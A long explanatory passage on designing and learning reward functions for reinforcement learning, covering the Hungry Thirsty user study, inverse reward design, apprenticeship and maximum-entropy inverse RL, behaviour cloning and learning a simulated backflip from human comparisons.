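| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

P25 ranked the states by how good each one seemed, with being neither hungry nor thirsty as the best and being both as the worst. The best policy for this reward, though, is to stand at the water and drink forever.

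A rough calculation shows why. An agent that keeps drinking stays hungry but not thirsty and earns about 0.3 per step. At the food it earns 1 per step, which is 0.7 more, but only until it gets thirsty. That takes about 10 steps on average, so a visit to the food gains about 7. The agent then has to walk back while hungry and thirsty, earning −1 per step, 1.3 less than it would have earned by drinking. If the water is nine steps away, the maximum on the small grid, the agent loses nearly 12 on the walk back. It does better by never leaving the water, even though its score is then zero.

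Most participants (83%) reasoned as P25 did, by weighing how good each state is in itself. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time, and even they did not always act on it. P23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to stay at the water. But P23's own reward function gives 0.5 for that state, and it fails when the food and water are in opposite corners. The same habit of judging one step at a time could produce a crash penalty that seems large compared with the reward for one step but is tiny compared with the total reward for a trip.

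### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also tested whether a reward function that works well in one training set-up works well in another. They took 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, trained 10 agents on each with Q-learning, and ranked the functions by the agents' scores during training. They then changed the discount factor and ranked them again.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 for 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 for 0.8 and 0.5. Knowing which rewards did well under one discount factor therefore barely helped to predict which would do well under another.

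One of the functions gives 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In a repeat with 1,000 runs per setting, its average total score was between 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8.

The discount factor also affects which policy is best, so part of this is not really a matter of tuning. At a discount factor of 0.5, a reward nine steps away counts for only 0.2% of its value, so an agent at the water has little reason to walk to distant food. The learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best, but the correlation between two learning rates was also low, at 0.11.

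Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on 107 reward functions that participants had written during the study. The rankings of the reward functions under PPO and A2C had a correlation of 0.25, and the other five pairs of algorithms had correlations between −0.08 and 0.13. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 was the plain reward that matches the score.

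Participants also overfitted when choosing which reward function to submit. Of the 22 who had tried several and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted. Booth and colleagues counted someone as having overfitted if a reward function the participant had discarded clearly outperformed the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. Participant P20 discarded a reward function that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms, DDQN, and submitted one that scored 1,031.

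This definition of overfitting is broad. A lead of 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes met it, which is only four extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode. Participants who tried several rewards also had several chances to be counted as overfitting, with three algorithms for each reward. P20's case is dramatic, but the figure of 15 probably includes some much milder ones.

The study has other limits. It covers one task, and 29 of the 30 participants were students, though 17 of those were doing PhDs. They had only an hour, and those whose agents came in the top ten earned a $10 bonus, so they had a reason to prefer a reward that trained an agent quickly to one that described the task faithfully. More experienced designers with more time might do better. But the participants knew the score in advance and had only four numbers to choose, whereas designers of a driving reward have many more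 and no score to copy.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers often write the wrong reward, an agent might do better not to take it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer designs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass. The robot later comes across lava, which her reward function doesn't cover, and drives into it.

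Their method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. If w is the true reward, the probability that she writes w′ is proportional to exp(β × V), where V is the true return that a robot trained on w′ would earn in the training environment and β is a measure of the designer's competence. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the one she wrote.

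In the example, a true reward with a heavy penalty for lava and one with no penalty would have led to the same behaviour on dirt and grass. The written reward is therefore no evidence of whether lava should be penalised, and the robot remains uncertain about it. If the robot also plans cautiously, it goes around the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that this approach substantially outperformed taking the reward literally. Computing an exact answer takes a lot of computation, because it requires working out how a robot would behave under every reward the designer might have written.

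Booth and colleagues think their results support this view, since many of their participants' rewards worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones. But the method depends on the written reward working in the environment the designer wrote it for. Five of the 30 rewards failed even with food and water in adjacent corners, and an agent that assumed the designer was competent would draw the wrong conclusion from them.

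Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, use the same inference to make rewards easier to design. A designer usually has to find one reward that works in several environments, and a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one often spoils it in another. In their method, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the program infers a common reward that would explain them all.

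They tested this on people recruited online, who set the weights of a reward function with sliders. Thirty worked on a grid with different kinds of terrain. Another 60 worked on a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Across the two tasks, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single one. In environments the participants had not seen, it also led to 69.8% less regret, which is the true return the robot loses by not acting optimally.

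The saving in time was clear with five environments but not statistically significant with three, seven or nine. The method helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. When every environment contained all of them, it did about as well as writing a single reward, because the designer had to balance all the features at once either way.

Ratner and colleagues also showed the participants the path that the robot should take, which they had computed from a hidden true reward, and asked them to find weights that reproduced it. The experiment therefore measures how quickly people can turn known behaviour into weights. A real designer would not be given the path and would need extra time to work out what the robot should do in each environment.

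### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

It may be easier to say which of two drives is better than to score either one. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* uses such judgements to check a reward function before anyone trains an agent on it. A person ranks a set of trajectories, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well that ranking agrees with the ranking by return under the reward function. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

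The paper's example resembles the test for crash penalties. A successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above parking, although a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

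This example also shows that, because the coefficient gives every pair the same weight, a reward can score fairly well while being wrong about the one comparison that matters for safety. Anyone using the coefficient to choose a driving reward should look at which pairs disagree as well as the total.

In the user study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the numbers, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a chart of the two rankings as well. They rated the work as less demanding with the added information. Their average time fell from 661 seconds to 334 with the coefficient and 393 with the chart, but with so few people neither difference was statistically significant.

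Those times don't include the work of ranking the trajectories. No expert did that work in this study, because the researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the known score. The participants also chose between finished reward functions instead of writing their own. The result is good evidence that a reliable ranking helps people reject bad rewards, at least in this one task. How much a ranking would help someone writing a reward function from scratch has yet to be tested. A more radical approach drops the handwritten reward and learns one from people's comparisons.

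### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also tune rewards by trial and error, and it can produce candidates much faster than a person can. In Eureka, the model writes a batch of candidate rewards as code. Eureka then runs training with each one and uses the results of the best to guide the next batch.

Eureka picks the candidate reward function whose trained policy does best on a separate measure of success supplied by the designer, such as how often a robot presses a button. This measure can be much cruder than a training reward because it only has to rank finished policies, but if it is wrong, the search will select the wrong behaviour. The humanoid robots that scored well on their benchmark but looked unnatural to human raters show how easily this can happen. The chosen reward function is also likely to overfit to the training setup, since each candidate is judged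 with a single algorithm and a fixed length of training.

Other methods have the model judge states instead of writing code. Klissarov and colleagues compared several approaches in 2025. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) summarises their results. Rewards written as code matched the task better than rewards based on the similarity between a state and a description of the goal, but they required a useful symbolic description of the environment. The most effective approach was to train a reward function on a language model's comparisons of situations, though the learned rewards were still noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

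Müller and Kudenko reduce this danger by keeping the true reward, which is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. A small model that can interpret images compares pairs of pictures from the environment and selects the one closer to the goal. A second program learns from these choices to give each state a score, Φ. The agent also receives the reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged.

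The score is zero in every state that ends an episode, as the guarantee requires when episodes are finite, and stays below 0.9 everywhere else. Shaping can therefore subtract up to 0.9 on the final step to the goal, but the reward of 1 for success still leaves the agent with a gain.

If the model's answers are poor, the agent may learn more slowly, but the best policy remains the same. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F (Wang and colleagues, 2024), uses the reward learned from the model's answers as its only reward, so a mistake can change the task. Müller and Kudenko report that their shaping sped up learning in two sets of simulated robot tasks, even though the small model's answers were less accurate than a large model's.

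Both Eureka and this method still need a task metric. Eureka uses it to choose among candidate reward functions, and Müller and Kudenko use it as the reward. RL-VLM-F can train an agent from a written description of the goal alone, but someone then has to judge whether the agent has achieved the intended goal.

A test of success is easy to write for opening a drawer, but a test for driving would have to include an acceptable crash rate, and checking that rate takes a great deal of driving. By the usual statistical rule, a car must drive about 1.5 million km without a crash to establish with 95% confidence that it crashes less than once per 500,000 km. Testing just 10 candidate reward functions to that standard would take 15 million km, presumably in a simulator, which would have to model crashes realistically. A few hundred short test drives could not distinguish a car that crashes every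 500,000 km from one that crashes every 5,000 km.

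## Highway driving learned from two minutes of demonstration

Many people, including Abbeel and Ng, can drive but can't write a reward function for driving. Abbeel and Ng point out that people teach teenagers to drive by demonstrating, which is much easier than stating a reward function. Their method therefore replaces the reward with recordings of an expert. It finds a policy that performs about as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, though it may never recover that function.

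### Features with unknown weights

The method starts from an MDP\R with known transitions. The designer adds k features, such as whether the car is in the right lane or touching another car. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1 that a program can compute from the state. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features, R∗(s) = w∗ · φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w∗ is an unknown list of weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

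The feature expectations of a policy, written μ(π), are the average discounted totals of each feature that the policy accumulates. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's expected return is w∗ · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected return, whatever the weights are.

Suppose there are two features, being in the right lane and keeping a safe gap, and the expert's feature expectations are (3, 5). If both weights are 0.5, the expert's return is 4. If they are 0.2 and 0.8, it is 4.6. Any other policy with the same feature expectations gets the same return as the expert with either set of weights, so an agent can match the expert's return without knowing which weights are right.

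A near match is also good enough. If a policy's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, written μE, then

|w∗ · μ(π) − w∗ · μE| ≤ ‖w∗‖ × ‖μ(π) − μE‖ ≤ 1 × ε.

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. The second holds because a vector whose entries have absolute values adding up to at most 1 has a length of at most 1. For example, a policy at (3, 4) is 1 away from the expert at (3, 5), so its return differs from the expert's by at most 1. The difference is exactly 1 if the expert cares only about the safe gap.

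### Three policies that average out to the expert

The remaining problem is to find a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm does this in a loop:

1. Pick any policy and take its feature expectations as the current point.
2. Subtract the current point from the expert's feature expectations, and use the result as the weights of a trial reward. Stop if the distance between the two points is at most ε.
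3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the trial reward.
4. Draw a line from the current point to the new policy's feature expectations. Move the current point to the place on that line closest to the expert, and go back to step 2.

With the expert at (3, 5) and a first policy at (0, 4), the algorithm might run as follows.

| Round | Current point | Trial weights | Distance to expert | Best policy for those weights |
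|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 4) | (3, 1) | 3.16 | (5, 4) |
| 2 | (3, 4) | (0, 1) | 1 | (3, 6) |
| 3 | (3, 5) | none | 0 | none |

In round 1 the expert scores much higher than the current policy on the right-lane feature, so the trial reward favours the right lane and produces a policy at (5, 4). The closest point to the expert on the line from (0, 4) to (5, 4) is (3, 4), three fifths of the way along. In round 2 this point falls short of the expert only on the safe-gap feature, and the new policy is at (3, 6). The expert lies halfway between (3, 4) and (3, 6), so the distance falls to zero.

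Each current point is the average of a mixture of policies. The point (3, 4) comes from using the first policy with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6. Moving halfway to the third policy halves both probabilities, so the final mixture uses the three policies with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Its average is 0.2 × (0, 4) + 0.3 × (5, 4) + 0.5 × (3, 6) = (3, 5). The agent draws one of the three policies at the start of each drive and follows it for the whole drive.

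The mixture matches the expert only on average. One drive in five follows the arbitrary policy that the algorithm started with, which may be terrible. The designer can instead examine the policies and choose one. For any weights, at least one policy falls short of the expert by at most ε, because their average does. The designer never has to examine more than k + 1 policies.

The trial weights are not an estimate of the expert's reward. In the example, (3, 5) lies inside the triangle formed by the other three policies, so the expert isn't optimal for any nonzero weights, including both sets of trial weights. The algorithm still matches the expert because the guarantee depends only on the feature expectations.

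Abbeel and Ng also give a max-margin version of step 2, which picks the weights under which the expert beats every earlier policy by the largest margin. They prove that both versions stop after a number of rounds of order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ).

To be within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to record

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trajectories. Neither formula contains the number of states, so a huge environment needs no more demonstrations than a small one if the features are the same. The second formula is cautious, however. With 15 features, a tolerance of 10% of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, it asks for about 19,000 trajectories. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment has 15 features and used one trajectory per driving style.

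### A test with a known reward

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a grid of 128 × 128 squares, where they could score the result because they had set the reward themselves. They divided the grid into 64 blocks and gave each block a 10% chance of containing a reward. The agent could choose among four directions, but 30% of its moves went in a random direction. The 64 features recorded which block the agent was in, and the expert followed the best policy.

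Abbeel and Ng compared their method with three ways of copying the expert. The first repeats the expert's action in any square the expert visited in the demonstrations and moves at random elsewhere. The other two use how often the expert took each action in the same block. One draws an action at random in those proportions, and the other always takes the most frequent action. Abbeel and Ng's method came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the others needed. The two block-based methods never reached the expert's level, because the right move can vary within a block.

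The comparison favours the method in one respect, because it had the exact transition probabilities and a program that could compute the best policy for any trial reward, while the copiers had only the recordings. The features could also express the true reward exactly. The result is best read as showing how much can be learned from a few demonstrations once someone has supplied a good model of the world and the right features.

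### Five ways to drive

In the driving simulator, the car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic. It can steer into one of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Five features record which of these positions the car is in, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane. A distance of zero means a collision.

One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. Sampling ten times per second gave 1,200 samples per style. For each style, the algorithm then ran for 30 rounds, and Abbeel and Ng picked one of the resulting policies by inspection. The table gives the share of samples with a collision and the weight on collisions in the trial reward that produced the chosen policy.

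| Style | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.0767 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.67% | 13.32% | +0.2340 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.1056 |
| Right lane nasty: return to the road to hit cars | 6.00% | 5.69% | +0.1079 |
| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 6.00% | 5.42% | +0.0094 |

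The weights mostly make sense. Two demonstrations have the same share of collisions, 6%, but one driver was aiming at other cars while the second was ignoring them. The weight on collisions is large for the driver who was aiming and close to zero for the one who wasn't.

Abbeel and Ng had no true reward with which to score these policies, so they could say only that each one reproduced the demonstrated style "qualitatively". Some matches are loose. For example, the nasty demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent 32%.

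The weights also don't reliably estimate how bad a crash is, and Abbeel and Ng make guarantees only about the behaviour. In the nice style, a sample in the right lane is worth 0.0318, so about two and a half samples, or a quarter of a second, offset one sample in collision. This is similar to the crash penalties in hand-written driving rewards.

Two minutes of driving also contain very little information about rare events. At 25 metres per second, the car covers 3 km. By the usual statistical rule, 3 km without a crash shows with 95% confidence only that the driver crashes less than once per kilometre on average. The learned "nice" policy was in collision for about one sample in 10,000. If each collision lasted a single sample, the car would collide about once every 25 km, which would be a very poor record on a real road.

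### What the designer still has to supply

The demonstrations for all five styles took ten minutes and spared the designer from setting the weights by hand, but the designer still had to choose the features. A poor choice can fail to rule out bad driving. Abbeel and Ng mention frequent lane changes as something drivers try to avoid, yet none of their 15 features counts lane changes. A car that weaved constantly could match the expert's features perfectly as long as it spent the right share of time in each lane.

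If the true reward differs slightly from the closest weighted sum of the features, the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest difference in any state. A designer could avoid this mismatch by using a separate feature for every state and action, but the number of features, k, would then be enormous, and the number of demonstrations the theorem requires grows slightly faster than k.

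The method also needs a model or simulator, and it solves a full reinforcement learning problem in every round. Abbeel and Ng ran thirty rounds for each of five driving styles, or 150 problems in all, which was practical because they solved a simplified version of a small simulation. Where a single training run takes days, the computation could easily require more resources than the demonstrations.

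### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Sometimes the designer wants the reward itself, not just a policy that matches the expert's. They could use the reward to explain why the expert acted in a certain way, or to train an agent for a changed environment. Recovering it is harder than matching the policy because many rewards fit the same behaviour.

Ng and Russell characterised all of these rewards in their 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. As The Gradient explains, a policy that takes action a₁ in every state is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

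(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P₁ and Pₐ contain the transition probabilities for the expert's action and an alternative action a, and R contains the reward of each state. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the expert's policy. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high under the expert's action as under any other action.

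In the two-room world, an expert who goes left into room L shows only that a step there is worth at least as much as a step in room R. The rewards for L and R could be 1 and 0, 1 and 0.6, or −5 and −100. They could also both be 0, which is consistent with any expert's behavior.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the expert's actions better than the next best ones by the largest margin, with a limit on the size of the rewards. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the first rule assigns 1 to room L and −1 to room R. They also suggested preferring small rewards that are zero in most states. Both rules are heuristics. The expert's behaviour is evidence only that room R is no better than room L, not that it is unpleasant.

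Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for every compatible reward in problems with a fixed number of steps. Leaving out the step numbers, it is

r(s, a) = −A(s, a) × [1 if the expert never takes a in s, otherwise 0] + V(s) − E[V(s′)],

where A can be any function that is never negative, and V can be any function of the state that is zero after the last step. The A term penalises actions that the expert avoids. The V terms have the same form as reward shaping, which changes the numbers but not the best policy. Demonstrations can't show how large the penalties are or which shaping is present.

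This ambiguity weakens the argument that a reward transfers better than a policy. In the two-room world, a reward of 1 for choosing "left" at the start, and nothing afterwards, explains the expert's behavior just as well as a reward of 1 per step in room L. If a builder swaps the corridors, an agent with the reward for room L takes the right-hand corridor and reaches room L, but an agent with the reward for "left" ends up in the wrong room. Zhao and colleagues prove that a learned reward can transfer, but only to environments similar enough to the original.

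Watching the same expert in the altered building would resolve the ambiguity, because an expert who now goes right can't be after a reward for "left". Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) found that, for experts who randomise their actions to a certain degree, demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can resolve much of the ambiguity. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) makes the related point that several kinds of feedback about the same reward constrain it more than demonstrations alone. The designer then needs more varied data and may have to find or build a second environment.

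### Choosing a reward by how well it predicts the expert

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) deals with the ambiguity by assuming that the expert usually, but not always, takes the better option. When each action always leads to the same next state, the probability of a route is proportional to exp(θ · f), where f is the route's feature totals and θ is the reward weights. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

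Suppose a driver has two routes to work and takes the main road on 73% of days and the back streets on 27%. If the driver always chose the best route, this mix would mean the two were worth exactly the same. In the maximum-entropy model, the main road's reward is higher by log(73/27), or about 1. A reward of zero everywhere would predict an even split, which fits the record less well, so the method rejects it.

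The name comes from a principle in statistics. Many distributions over routes match the expert's average features, and the principle is to choose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those the match requires. That distribution is the exponential formula above. A program finds the weights θ by repeatedly comparing the expert's average features with those the model predicts and adjusting θ by the difference. Once the two are equal, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here as well. The result is a single policy with some randomness in it, instead of a mixture that includes an arbitrary starting policy.

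The maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to whole routes, which affects its predictions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. A model in which the driver chooses at each junction gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road map had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They trained it on about 1,850 trips and used it to predict the routes of 7,403 others from their start and end points.

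| Method | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvements over the other methods are statistically significant but modest. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route already predicts 72% of the distance, and the best method still gets nearly half of the trips substantially wrong. The data were easy to collect because the GPS recorded drivers doing their ordinary work, without anyone asking them to demonstrate anything.

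When actions have uncertain results, the method's exact calculation is generally intractable, so Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. The method also leaves some of the ambiguity about the reward unresolved. Shaping changes the total reward of every route between the same two points by the same amount, which doesn't affect the routes' probabilities, so no number of trips can reveal it.

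### How much data it takes to recover the rewards

Instead of choosing one reward, a program can try to estimate the whole set of compatible rewards and leave the choice for later. Metelli and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method for this needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as

H³SA/ε² × (log(1/δ) + S),

where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the requirement by eight, and with many states it grows with the square of their number. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this bound up to logarithmic factors. Even so, the method has to be able to query both the environment and the expert in any state it likes, which is rarely possible with a human driver. Finding just one suitable reward isn't free either. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement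 Learning* (2021) shows that the samples needed for this grow at least as n log n with n states.

Abbeel and Ng's bound on demonstrations doesn't depend on the number of states. It isn't directly comparable to Metelli and colleagues' result, because Abbeel and Ng assume the transition probabilities are known, while Metelli and colleagues count the samples needed to learn them. The goals also differ, and performing as well as the expert on one task requires much less information than knowing every reward the expert might have.

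Metelli and colleagues also found that small estimation errors can badly distort the inferred rewards when a method assumes that reward depends only on the state, as many do, including Abbeel and Ng's. Suppose the expert's action leads to a good state very slightly more often than the alternative does. A tiny error in the estimated probabilities can reverse this order, and the program will then infer that the good state is the worse one. With rewards between −1 and 1, the estimated set of rewards can be off by 1 or more, however small the error in the probabilities.

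For existing recordings, Zhao and colleagues designed an algorithm that deliberately underestimates rewards. An overestimate in a rarely visited state would attract the agent there, while an underestimate mostly keeps it in familiar states. According to *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), this approach needs at most about H⁴S²C∗/ε² samples, where C∗ is larger when the recordings cover the relevant states less well.

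### Drivers who make mistakes

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is relative to the expert, so an agent that matches a mediocre driver will be mediocre too. Ziebart and colleagues' model allows for occasional poor choices but assumes that serious mistakes are much rarer than slight ones. A driver who always takes a slow road out of habit will therefore appear to prefer it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators. Each has a declared limit on how far its return falls short of the best possible return. Each limit becomes a linear constraint on the reward, and the method keeps only the rewards that satisfy all the constraints.

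In the two-room world, an action is worth nine times the reward per step in the room it leads to. Suppose one demonstrator goes left and falls at most 0.9 short of the best return. Then the reward per step in room R is at most 0.1 higher than in room L. If a second demonstrator goes right and falls at most 4.5 short, the reward per step in room L is at most 0.5 higher than in room R. Together, the two demonstrations show that the reward per step in L minus that in R is between −0.1 and 0.5, even though at least one demonstrator may have chosen the wrong room.

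Kim and colleagues prove that the set of remaining rewards can only shrink as data are added. They also show that this set can come close to the set for an optimal demonstrator even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, provided that the demonstrations cover enough of the environment. A reward of zero still satisfies every constraint, so the method needs a further rule to pick a useful reward. Someone also has to set a limit on how suboptimal each demonstrator is. That may be easy when the demonstrators have known records, but stating the limit as an amount of return requires a claim about the reward, which nobody could write down.

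### Copying the driver directly

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to use demonstrations, treats them as examples of the right answer. It trains a program to predict the expert's action from the state, just as other programs learn to label photographs. It needs no reward, features, simulator or reinforcement learning. Sun and van der Schaar mention its use in ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988.

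The best-known weakness of copying an expert's actions is that errors can compound. A program that drifts towards the kerb reaches states the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow, so it is likely to make another mistake. An agent that plans with a reward and a model can work out how to get back to the road.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that a program that errs with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. In a two-minute drive of 1,200 steps with an error rate of one in 10,000, a program that recovered at once from every error would make 0.12 mistakes on average, but the bound rises to 144 if a single error can leave it lost for the rest of the drive.

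Their remedy, DAgger, puts the program in control and has the expert give the right action for each state it reaches. The program then trains on these answers and all the earlier ones, and the process repeats. The extra loss falls to about uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. When an expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. Ross and colleagues report that DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

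DAgger takes much more of the expert's time than recording a demonstration does, because the expert has to keep answering questions throughout training. It also lets a half-trained program steer, which is harmless in a racing game but not on a motorway.

More recent theory suggests that plain copying often works better than its reputation implies. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, a standard training objective that favours giving high probability to the expert's actions. In the simplest case, the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and the program has a finite list of candidate policies that includes the expert's. Suppose the program keeps a candidate that agrees with the expert throughout n recorded drives. A candidate that would depart from the expert on a large share of drives would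 almost certainly have done so in one of the recordings. The chance of any departure on a new drive is therefore at most of order log(number of candidates)/n, and a departure can lose at most the whole return for that drive.

If the reward for each step is at most 1, the loss then grows in proportion to the length of the drive instead of its square. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, methods such as DAgger can't improve on this. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the gap between the copy and the expert didn't grow with the length of the task, after adjusting for the larger total reward.

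The result depends on two conditions that a human driver may not meet. The list of candidates has to include the expert's own policy, which is doubtful if the driver reacts to things the sensors don't record. The expert must also be consistent. If the expert acts partly at random, the loss can again grow with the square of the length, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Foster and colleagues accept that copying is often unstable in practice and that asking the expert during training probably helps, and they think current theory is too coarse to explain why.

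## A simulated backflip learned from human comparisons

Demonstrations are of little use when nobody can perform the task. A person would struggle to steer the joints of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, through a backflip, but can easily tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained Hopper to do repeated backflips from 900 such judgements. They also wrote a reward for the same movement by hand and recorded how long that took, so the human time each method required is known.

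### An hour of comparing or two hours of coding

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post published with the paper, gives these figures:

| | Learned from comparisons | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | Under an hour | Two hours |
| What people supplied | About 900 choices between clips | A short formula |
| Result | Repeated backflips | Backflips, but "a lot less elegant" |

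The formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed). It takes only a few lines of code, so the two hours presumably went into deciding what to include.

This is a single anecdote about one movement. The researchers who invented the method also made the comparisons, wrote the rival reward and judged which backflip was more elegant. The post doesn't give the number of training runs included in the two hours, and the hour of comparing leaves out building the software. With a different programmer, the twofold difference in time could easily disappear. The handwritten reward also worked, so the backflip is a task for which people can write a reward. The anecdote is reasonable evidence that comparing can be as quick as coding when a movement is easy to judge, but it can't support an estimate for other tasks.

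The agent needed about 70 hours of simulated experience, which the computer ran much faster than real time. The person saw 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, which last 45 minutes in total, or about 1% of the agent's simulated time.

### From choices to a reward function

The method starts from an MDP\R. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie or says that they can't tell. The program discards the "can't tell" answers and counts a tie as half a vote for each clip.

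A neural network predicts a reward for each step. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals of the predicted rewards over the two clips, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other in the same way. The loss for a comparison is −log P(chosen clip), and training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of these losses.

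For example, predicted totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73 that the person prefers the first clip. If the person picks the first clip, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If they pick the second, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the second clip's total relative to the first's.

Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore can't reveal a constant added to every step, so Christiano and colleagues rescale the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. The size of the difference depends on how often people disagree with the prediction. If a rater always preferred the first clip, the difference would grow towards infinity. To allow for mistakes, the researchers assume that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers 0.73 to 0.71 and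 caps every predicted probability at 95%.

The researchers chose comparisons over scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. On the robot tasks, training the reward model to predict comparisons also worked much better than training it to predict the true total reward of each clip. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

### Acting, asking and refitting

Three processes run at the same time:

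1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy using the predicted rewards.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to the person.
3. The program refits the reward network to the answers collected so far.

As the agent improves, it reaches states that earlier clips didn't show, so the person has to keep comparing new clips. The program requests comparisons most often at the start and less often later.

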